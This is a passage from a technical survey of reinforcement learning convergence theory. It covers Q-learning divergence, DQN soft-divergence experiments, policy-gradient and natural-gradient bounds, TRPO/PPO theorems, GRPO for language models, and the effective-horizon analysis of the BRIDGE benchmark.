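The theorem requires an agent that takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise strongly favours the actions it rates highest. This preference must vary smoothly with the weights, so the proof does not cover the usual rule of always taking the top-rated action except when exploring. Because the agent favours top-rated actions, its data is nearly on-policy for the policy that the target assumes. The counterexamples do not contradict the theorem because they fix the sampling frequencies.

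Boundedness is much weaker than convergence. The weights may keep changing forever inside the set, and the theorem does not guarantee that any point in it gives a good policy. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the correct values in the tabular case, with a similar rule for choosing actions. They also cite a 2023 result by Daniel Kane and colleagues that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when the correct Q-function is linear in the features.

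Their experiment adds little support. They ran linear Q-learning on Baird's example for 1,500 steps, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs. But in their description, every action leads to the seventh state, so an agent in one continuous run would update only there after its first step. It would not make the repeated updates at the other six states that cause the divergence.

### Deep Q-networks on 57 games

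The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, combines all three parts of the triad. It adds a replay buffer and a target network to ordinary Q-learning. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and the program trains on random samples from it. Random sampling breaks up runs of similar data, but the buffer also makes the data more off-policy because they come from a mixture of older policies. The target network is a copy of the main network that computes the targets and changes only when the program refreshes it.

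A target network slows the divergence in the two-state example but does not stop it. While the copy stays at $\bar w$, the weight moves towards $1.8\bar w$, and the next refresh copies the new weight into $\bar w$. With a refresh every 100 steps, $w$ grows about 1.8-fold between refreshes, compared with 2,200-fold over the same number of steps without a target network. After 13 refreshes, it has still grown about 2,000-fold.

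Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often such growth happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They clipped the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called it "soft divergence" if any estimate in a run exceeded that limit.

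No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. These are the rates for Q-learning without a target network:

| Setting | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| All settings together | 61% |
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
| Larger network | 67% |
| Uniform replay | 52% |
| Replay that strongly favours transitions with large errors | 77% |

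Waiting ten steps before bootstrapping puts more real rewards into the target and reduces the weight of the estimate. Favouring certain transitions makes the data more off-policy. Both effects matched the researchers' predictions. They had also expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less, but larger networks diverged more.

The choice of target mattered just as much. Double Q-learning reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. About 10% of runs diverged softly with the usual form, which evaluates with the target network. The rate was 33% with a variant that also corrected the overestimation but evaluated with the main network.

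Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable number, $u$, which made the estimates $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The values first grew and then converged to zero. A counterexample for one formula may therefore not apply to a more flexible one, though nobody has proved that the estimates of deep networks recover in general.

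Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse. Some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order. Many errors also fall below the threshold, because achievable values are usually far below 100. For example, an estimate of 90 for a position worth 5 would count as stable.

### Three neural-network theorems from 2026

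Recent theorems do prove convergence for neural networks, under assumptions that rule out these failures. The one closest to DQN is in Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*. Earlier analyses had treated replayed transitions as independent, and this one allows them to depend on each other. Training proceeds in $K$ stages. In each stage, the network fits targets from a frozen copy on $n$ transitions. Leaving out logarithms, the average gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most

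$$\frac{C\,\phi\,\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;n^{-s/(2s+2d)}\;+\;\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions that matter, and $s$ measures how smooth the target function is. $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\phi$ measures how well the data cover the relevant situations, and $C$ is a constant.

With $d=4$ and $s=1$, halving the first term takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times if the transitions were independent. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the second term falls below 1 after about 1,050 stages. Van Hasselt's runs refreshed the target network about 2,000 times, so 1,050 stages is realistic.

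The theorem also assumes Bellman completeness, which requires that for every function $f$ the network can represent, the average targets computed from $f$ form a function in a class that the network can approximate well. A weaker condition, realisability, requires only that the class of functions include the correct values. The two-state example is realisable but not complete, because the estimates $(w,2w)$ produce the targets $(2\gamma w,2\gamma w)$, which are not in the required ratio of 1 to 2.

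Baird's example is complete because its weights can represent any values, but it still diverges. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each stage finds the weights with the lowest possible loss. In Baird's example, those weights would fit all seven frozen targets exactly, which would reproduce the tabular calculation and shrink the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per stage. DQN instead takes a limited number of small gradient steps between refreshes. In van Hasselt's setup, it takes 625 steps, each using 32 transitions.

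The theorem also assumes that the random part of the target has the same distribution for every state and action. This is false even for the machine in the opening section, because the outcome is random when a good machine is kept but not when a machine is replaced.

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that cannot observe the full state and act on a short window of recent observations and actions. The method estimates values by TD on data from the current policy, so it largely avoids off-policy data. Its average shortfall from the best policy over $N$ interactions provably shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/6}$, so halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many interactions.

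Their network must have at least $N^2$ units per layer, where $N$ is the number of interactions. A million interactions would require $10^{12}$ units and about $10^{24}$ weights in every layer. During training, the program also keeps the weights close to their random initial values. A very wide network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, so arguments like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's can be applied again. Huang and colleagues tested the method on a maze with 7 possible observations and 4 actions. With a window of two steps, a table for that maze would need only about 3,000 entries.

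Deep V-learning fits a value for each state and uses a predictive model to choose actions. In *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, Kolomeytsev (2026) splits the error of each update into six parts, which come from fitting, reuse of transitions, construction of the targets, replay, choice of actions, and exploration. He proves that the policy's expected loss goes to zero for an idealised procedure that draws fresh transitions for every update and scores actions exactly. For the version people run, which uses a replay buffer, he proves only that the loss goes to zero if all six errors do.

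### Which assumptions a user can check

| Assumption | What a user can find out about a trained system |
|---|---|
| Realisability | Little, because the correct values are unknown |
| Bellman completeness | A persistently bad fit to frozen targets is evidence against it, but poor optimisation looks the same |
| Dependence between transitions fades quickly | Partly measurable from recorded data |
| The data cover what good policies would visit | Computable in a small, known environment, and otherwise mostly unknown |
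| Very wide layers | Known from the design, and false for practical networks |
| Exact minimisation at each stage | Longer training that lowers the loss disproves it, but no simple test confirms it |
| A fixed policy collects the data | Known from the program, and false for standard DQN |

Halgryn and colleagues tried to measure the third of these on three small tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, dependence along the agent's path faded slowly, and the exponential decay that would best suit the theory was not evident. Dependence faded much faster in the training batches, but they had drawn those batches with their own method, which takes consecutive blocks from the buffer. They consider DQN's usual method problematic for the theory, as it can draw the same transition twice.

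Coverage is hard to check because it depends on places the agent may never have visited. Even when coverage holds, its constant can be too large to be useful. In the 20-square corridor from the previous section, an agent that always moves forward is on the last square about 50,000 times as often as one that moves at random, and this ratio roughly doubles with every extra square.

Users can test some consequences of convergence. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, any value estimate above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ must be wrong. A stricter test is to run the trained policy many times and compare its average discounted return with the network's value estimates for the starting states. A large gap reveals bad estimates for those states, but a small gap does not rule out a better policy.

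## Policy gradients: from the convergence theorem to PPO in practice

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods include proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms in deep reinforcement learning, and the main methods for training language models with rewards. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), earlier work had shown that under smoothness assumptions these methods reach a point where the gradient is zero, but had not established how good the policy is at that point.

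### The softmax update

A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number $\theta(s,a)$ for each state and action and chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}.$$

Start with a bandit, a problem with one state where each action $a$ earns a fixed reward $r(a)$ and nothing follows. The expected reward is $J=\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)$. Raising $\theta(a)$ slightly raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

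$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big).$$

Actions that earn more than the current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With many states, the formula in Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, has the same shape:

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^\pi(s,a).$$

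$V^\pi$ is the expected discounted return, and $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the Q-value of the action minus the policy's average value in that state. Each iteration adds the step size $\eta$ times this gradient to $\theta$.

The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ causes most of the difficulty in the theory because, when the policy rarely chooses an action, each update barely changes that action's parameter, however good the action is.

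### Global convergence and its hidden constant

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method converges to the optimal value in every state. Their theorem assumes a table with one number per state-action pair, exact gradients, and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) states that the step size can be at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, or about $10^{-7}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The result is stronger than general theory would suggest, because the return is not a concave function of $\theta$ and gradient ascent could have converged to a lower local maximum.

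This first theorem was asymptotic. Mei and colleagues added a rate. For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, a single best action and a step size of 2/5, they bound the shortfall after $t$ iterations by

$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the smallest probability that the policy gives to the best action at any time during training. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and they proved that no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ is possible for this method. If the policy starts by choosing uniformly among $K$ actions, then $c=1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. In general $c$ depends on the rewards and the starting policy, and a user cannot calculate it in advance. The version for many states contains a similar constant.

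### The plateau

A bandit with two actions, which earn 1 and 0, shows what the constant does. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action. The update raises its number by $\eta p(1-p)$ and lowers the other one by the same amount. If $\tau$ stands for the step size times the number of iterations, then for small steps

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau}=2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

While $p$ is small, this is roughly $2p^2$, and getting from $p$ to one half takes about $1/(2p)$ units of $\tau$. The table gives the values from the full equation. Its last column is for the natural policy gradient, a variant explained below:

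| Starting probability of the better action | Units of $\tau$ to reach one half, softmax gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 13.8 |

With $\eta=2/5$, the 506 units in the middle row are about 1,270 iterations. Mei and colleagues' upper bound is ten million, which is valid but very loose here. The approach to the optimum is also slow, since by symmetry going from one half to 0.999 takes another 506 units.

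A policy can also reach a plateau during training. Mei and colleagues plot an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action's probability grows first and becomes dominant. The best action's probability then has to grow from well below 0.01, while its reward is only slightly above the average. When the update equation is integrated from this start, the policy takes several thousand iterations to get close to the optimum.

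### A chain that defeats the method

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, turned this weakness into a lower bound. They make conditions easy for the learner. Gradients are exact, every state is equally likely as the start, the initial policy chooses uniformly, and no state has more than three actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For every discount factor above 0.96, every large enough number of states $|S|$ and every step size $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$, there is an MDP on which the method needs at least

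$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations before the average shortfall over all states is 0.07 or less. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive and do not depend on the problem. Li and colleagues do not give their values, so the formula shows how the time grows but not how long any particular problem takes.

The MDP has a chain of main states whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. At each one, the best action pays off only once the policy has learned to act well at states earlier in the chain. Until then, other actions have higher value under the current policy, so gradient updates lower the best action's probability. By the time that action pays off, its probability is tiny and the policy is on a plateau.

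The delays compound. Each of the first two states takes at least $|S|/\eta$ iterations, and each later state takes, up to a constant, $t^{1.5}$ iterations, where $t$ is the number for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if state 1 takes 1,000 iterations, state 3 takes about 32,000, state 5 about 5.6 million and state 21 about $10^{173}$.

This does not contradict Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, which covers this MDP too. The method does converge on it.

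One repair is to add a penalty that grows as any probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this log barrier makes the number of iterations polynomial, on the order of

$$\frac{D^2\,|S|^2\,|A|^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $D$ measures how poorly the starting distribution covers the states that an optimal policy visits. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1$ and the best possible coverage, $D=1$, this is still about $10^{17}$. Practitioners more often add a bonus for entropy, which rewards randomness in the policy. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the error then shrinks exponentially, but the policy converges to the optimum of the altered objective instead of the original one.

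### The natural policy gradient

Sham Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient in 2001. It measures a step by how much the action probabilities change and not by how much $\theta$ changes. For a tabular softmax policy the update becomes

$$\theta(s,a)\leftarrow\theta(s,a)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The factors $d(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$ no longer appear, so there is no plateau. In the two-action bandit, the log-odds increase by $\eta$ per iteration wherever the policy starts, which produces the last column of the table above.

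Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of iterations needed for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ is no more than

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 20,000 iterations for $\varepsilon=1$ and about 290,000 for $\varepsilon=0.07$, regardless of the number of states and actions.

The formula gives the number of iterations, not the amount of experience an agent needs. Each iteration uses the exact advantage of every action in every state, including actions the policy almost never takes. An agent that learns from samples must try the better action to find out that it is better, and when $p=0.001$ it needs 1,000 samples on average to try it once.

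When a formula with shared weights replaces the table, an error term appears that more iterations do not remove. Apart from constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the squared error from limited data, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the squared error of the best fit, and $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the features. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=1$, a best-fit error of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 10, a tenth of the largest achievable value.

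### The theorem behind TRPO

Li and colleagues suggest that their comparison helps to explain why PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), work well, since both descend from the natural gradient. TRPO also has a theorem of its own. John Schulman and colleagues, who published the algorithm in 2015, proved that for any current policy $\pi$ and any new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

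$J$ is the true return, and $L_\pi(\pi')$ is a prediction of it that assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old one. $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

At $\pi'=\pi$, the right-hand side equals the current return. Repeatedly choosing $\pi'$ to maximise the right-hand side would therefore never lower the return from one policy to the next.

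The penalty makes the steps tiny. At $\gamma=0.99$ its coefficient is $39{,}600\,\epsilon$. If the KL divergence is $k$ in every state, a standard inequality limits the predicted gain to about $141\,\epsilon\sqrt k$. The gain can exceed the penalty only if $k$ is below about 0.000013, which is enough to raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 50.25%. TRPO's usual limit on the divergence is 0.01, enough to raise it from 50% to about 57%. At that limit the penalty is $396\,\epsilon$ and the predicted gain is at most $14\,\epsilon$, so the theorem no longer rules out a worse policy.

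Both algorithms therefore replace parts of the theorem:

| | Theorem | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on change | penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state | cap on the average over visited states | clipped objective |
| Advantages | exact | estimated from samples | estimated from samples with a learned value network |
| Maximisation | exact | one approximate step, then a check on sampled data | many small gradient steps on the same data |
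| Never gets worse | proved | not proved | not proved |

PPO's objective uses the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probabilities of an action that the agent took. For each such action, with estimated advantage $\hat A$ and the common clipping range of 0.2, it is

$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. If the action was better than expected, the objective stops rising once $\rho$ passes 1.2. This removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't hold the ratio at 1.2. All actions share the network's weights, so updates for other actions can push the ratio higher, and the clipped term then has zero gradient and does not pull it back. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, call the link to TRPO "rather heuristic"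 and think this may be the main reason why theory about PPO is scarce.

### What the programs compute

In 2018, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and colleagues used simulated walking robots to test whether these algorithms behave as the theory describes. They estimated the same gradient repeatedly from separate batches of about 2,000 steps, the size practitioners use. The directions of these estimates were barely related to each other or to that of a much more accurate estimate made with far more data. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training. Training can still make progress if the directions are right on average, but such estimates are far from the exact gradients in the theorems above.

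They also checked the value network, which is meant to reduce noise in the advantage estimates. It fitted its training targets well but predicted the true values poorly. Using it reduced the noise in the gradient, though by much less than the true value function would have.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a companion study, examined details that PPO's standard code contains but its mathematical description omits or barely mentions, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, reducing the step size over time and using a particular weight initialisation. Without these details, PPO scored about the same as TRPO on two of the three main tasks. Adding them to TRPO brought it close to PPO on two tasks and ahead on the third. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO therefore came from these details rather than from the clipped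 objective. Rawat says of the whole field that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges or diverges.

Döring and colleagues found another such detail in the usual advantage estimator. It is a weighted average of $k$-step estimates, in which the weight is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each extra step. When only a few steps of an episode are left, the longest available estimate also receives the weight of all the longer ones that are missing. With $\lambda=0.95$ and ten steps left, it gets 63% of the total weight. Spreading the extra weight over all available estimates made PPO learn substantially faster on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task where the last moments matter most.

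### An update that is not the gradient of anything

In 2020, Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved a more basic result about the commonly used update. The correct gradient of the discounted return weights the contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most programs omit this factor but still use discounted advantages.

A task with two decisions shows the problem. In state 1, the agent continues to state 2 with probability $p$, which depends on $\theta_1$, and otherwise stops and earns nothing. In state 2 it earns 1 with probability $q$, which depends on $\theta_2$, and otherwise nothing. The discounted return is $\gamma pq$. Writing $p'$ and $q'$ for the derivatives, the correct gradient and the usual update are

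$$(\gamma\,p'q,\ \gamma\,p\,q')\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\gamma\,p'q,\ p\,q').$$

If the usual update were the gradient of some smooth function, the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to $\theta_1$. These derivatives are $\gamma p'q'$ and $p'q'$, which differ whenever $\gamma<1$. The update is therefore not the gradient of the discounted return, the undiscounted return or any other smooth function, and theorems about gradient ascent do not apply to it. Nota and Thomas also constructed an example in which the update converges to the worst possible policy by both measures of return.

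In this small task the two updates still move each number in the same direction, so the flaw does no harm. Döring and colleagues consider the omission harmless in general but keep the factor in their own analysis. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma=1$, which removes the problem.

### Convergence theorems for PPO

Döring and colleagues treat PPO as gradient ascent with an error that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Their theorem covers the reuse of shuffled data, which they had not seen covered in earlier results. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a policy whose log-probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and advantage estimates with a bias of at most $\delta$ everywhere. It also uses a symmetric form of clipping, whereas PPO clips on only one side, depending on the sign of the advantage.

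Döring and colleagues prove that at some point in training the expected squared gradient falls below a stated bound. Part of the bound shrinks with more rounds of data collection, but another part, proportional to $T^2\delta^2$ for episodes of $T$ steps, does not. They describe the constants as "huge" and meant to give structural understanding, not practical advice. They also call the assumption about the advantages undesirable but unavoidable, because there is little theory about how well deep networks learn values.

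A small gradient is weak evidence of a good policy. In the two-action bandit at $p=0.001$, the squared gradient is $2p^2(1-p)^2$, or about 0.000002, but the policy earns only a thousandth of the available reward.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the value network in the analysis instead of assuming good advantage estimates. Changes to the policy alter the values the network has to learn, and the network's errors distort the next change to the policy. The paper's theorem bounds both the gradient and the network's error. With suitable settings, both bounds shrink like $T^{-2/5}$, where $T$ is now the number of updates, so cutting them to a tenth takes about 316 times as many updates.

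This result needs several further assumptions:

- The value network can represent the true values exactly, and its training loss has a favourable shape around the best fit.
- Every relevant action keeps at least a probability $p_{\min}$.
- The average KL divergence from the data-collecting policy stays within a fixed budget at every update.
- The program does not normalise the advantages.

Standard PPO code usually normalises advantages, and the clipped objective does not enforce the KL budget. The second assumption is a problem for language models because one of the error terms is proportional to $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the minimum action probability, unless the user can establish a tighter bound on the probability ratios. If the actions are a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $p_{\min}$ can't exceed 1/100,000, so this factor is at least $10^{10}$. Su and colleagues state that their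 guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

### Training language models with rewards

When a language model is the agent, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Training a separate value network for a large language model takes a lot of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became well known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without one. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, every token in an answer gets the same credit, even those in a correct step of a failed solution.

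Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the group average is a good substitute for the value network. For a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the gradient estimate has the same error as that of an ideal method that knows the true average score, except for a term that shrinks with the square of the group size. The proof requires only that scores be bounded, a condition that is easily met in practice.

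Their convergence result needs much more. It assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which there is a single number $\mu>0$ such that, for all settings of the weights,

$$\lVert\text{gradient}\rVert^2\;\ge\;2\mu\times\text{shortfall}.$$

This condition rules out plateaus, because a large shortfall always comes with a large gradient. But it fails even for the two-action bandit, which is one prompt with two possible answers. There the squared gradient is $2p^2(1-p)^2$ and the shortfall is $1-p$, so $\mu$ can be at most $p^2(1-p)$, which goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If something kept $p$ between 0.001 and 0.999, a positive $\mu$ would exist, but it would be at most a millionth.

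Dividing by the standard deviation shortens the plateau. For 0-or-1 scores, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when correct answers are rare, so dividing by it enlarges those updates. With exact gradients, going from $p=0.001$ to $p=0.5$ in the two-action bandit takes about 32 units of $\tau$ instead of 506. The division also changes the objective. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO's objective is close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts, rather than the average success rate $p$. Both increase with $p$, but maximising them can lead to different trade-offs when raising the success rate on some prompts lowers it on others.

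*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a better convergence bound when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. For a single prompt, that means a success rate under 20% or over 80%. The proof guarantees only a small gradient, and it assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and a policy that is linear in fixed features before the softmax. It also assumes that the features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt has no effect on the answers to another. This rules out improvement on problems outside the training set, which is the main purpose of such training. In the paper's experiments, the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal early in training but became less so later. Dividing by the standard deviation improved results for a model with 1.5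 billion parameters and made no clear difference for one with 7 billion.

Real training also has to estimate the gradient from samples. At $p=0.001$, a group of 64 answers contains no correct one 94% of the time. All its advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) aims to diagnose and reduce this failure. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) derives a convergence rate for a related method by assuming that the standard deviation is independent of the gradient's direction, although the same answers determine both.

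*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a theorem about the success rate itself. It covers GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. Under mild assumptions, if each round finds the exact best policy for its objective, the success rate on a prompt converges to a value above the reference model's. If each round only approximates that policy, the rate stays near that value as long as the errors are small. The theorem guarantees an improvement but not how large it is, so a very low success rate could remain low.

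### How much the starting model matters

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study how the amount of training a model needs depends on what it could already do. They assume that each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. Training changes only the model's last layer, which is linear. They also assume that some choice of weights for this layer scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least $m$. During training, a checker marks each complete response as correct or incorrect.

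If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of the policy gradient brings the probability up to $1-\varepsilon$, on average, with about

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\Big(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

checks, leaving out logarithms. This is a finite-time guarantee of a good result and not merely of a small gradient. Its main condition, a starting model that sometimes succeeds, is one that a user can test by sampling.

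For prompts on which the starting model does no better than guessing, $1/\alpha$ becomes $k^N$, which is about $10^{47}$ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no other algorithm that learns from such checks can avoid this factor. If the checker also evaluates partial responses, the learner can find the correct tokens one at a time, and the factor drops to about $Nk$, or 500,000 in the same example.

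They looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, on 500 mathematics problems. The fully trained model gave correct answers a higher probability than the base version did over most of the range of difficulty. On the hardest problems, the estimated probability was zero for both, but a finite sample cannot distinguish zero from a very small probability. Other researchers cited in the paper argue that training with rewards does add new abilities.

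Real training runs can get around the lower bound. Training normally changes all the layers, so practice on easier problems can alter the features that are assumed fixed in the theorem. Most mathematics problems also have many acceptable derivations, so a first success is far more likely than if the model had to find one exact sequence of tokens.

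## Do the bounds predict which tasks deep reinforcement learning solves?

The sample bounds for Q-learning and the exponential lower bound for softmax policy gradients concern the hardest environments of a given size. PPO and DQN learn some video games within a few million steps and fail at others. Most bounds cannot predict which games these algorithms will learn, because they contain quantities, such as the number of states, that nobody knows for a typical game.

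Laidlaw and colleagues computed these quantities for BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments. Of these, 67 are based on Atari games, 55 on Procgen (a set of games with randomly generated levels) and 33 on MiniGrid (small grid worlds with doors and keys). They compared the resulting bounds with the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed.

### Turning games into tables

All the environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. To build a table, a program loads a known state into the game's simulator, tries an action it has not yet tried there, and records the reward and the next state. It repeats this until it has tried every action in every known state. It then merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same next states.

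Laidlaw and colleagues left out any version of a game with more than 100 million states. To stay below that limit, they cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and let the agent act only twice a second in most Atari games. The 30-step version of Pong therefore lasts 15 seconds.

The table gives the best possible return exactly, so success can be defined as reaching that return within 5 million steps. PPO succeeded in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

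### Five bounds against two algorithms

Let $T$ be the length of an episode, $A$ the number of actions and $S$ the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested four earlier kinds of bound:

- **Worst case.** If only one sequence of actions pays, an agent may have to try half of all $A^T$ sequences.
- **Covering length.** $L$ is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of having tried every action in every state.
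- **Planning window.** $W$ is the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose correctly if it ignores all later rewards.
- **Systematic exploration.** An algorithm called R-MAX assumes that every untried action pays the maximum. Each episode then either follows an optimal policy or tries something new, so $SA$ episodes are enough.

The table shows how well each bound matched the measurements. Each correlation compares how the bound and the measurements rank the environments that the algorithm solved. The last row is for the new quantity $H$, explained below.

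| Bound, in steps | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO | PPO's success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, $TA^T/2$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length, $TL$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window, $T^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Systematic exploration, $SAT$ | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
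| Effective horizon, $T^2A^H$ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

For PPO, the worst-case bound is barely better at predicting success than always guessing success, which would be right 61% of the time. The bound for systematic exploration is close in size but ranks the environments badly, probably because PPO and DQN explore at random. For DQN, the new quantity predicts success correctly 86% of the time, only slightly more often than the covering length and the planning window (both 85%).

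### Greedy on random play

The new quantity came from an unexpected finding. The table can be used to compute the Q-function of a policy that picks every action with equal probability. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state then amounts to acting as if all later play will be random. This rule is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments.

PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). In many of the remaining environments, a few rounds of value iteration on the random policy's Q-function are enough to make the greedy choice optimal.

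A task can have the property and still be hard. The 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, has it. But random play almost never earns any reward there, so the best action has only a tiny advantage, and an agent needs a huge number of random games to detect it. A measure of difficulty therefore has to include the number of games needed as well as whether the property holds.

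### The effective horizon, worked by hand

Laidlaw and colleagues built their measure around a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

1. Replay the actions chosen so far.
2. Try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, and finish the episode at random. Do this $m$ times for each sequence.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average return, and keep its first action.

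This takes $T^2A^km$ steps in total. Let $m_k$ be the smallest $m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead $k$. The effective horizon is

$$H=\min_k\,\big(k+\log_A m_k\big),$$

so GORP needs $T^2A^H$ steps.

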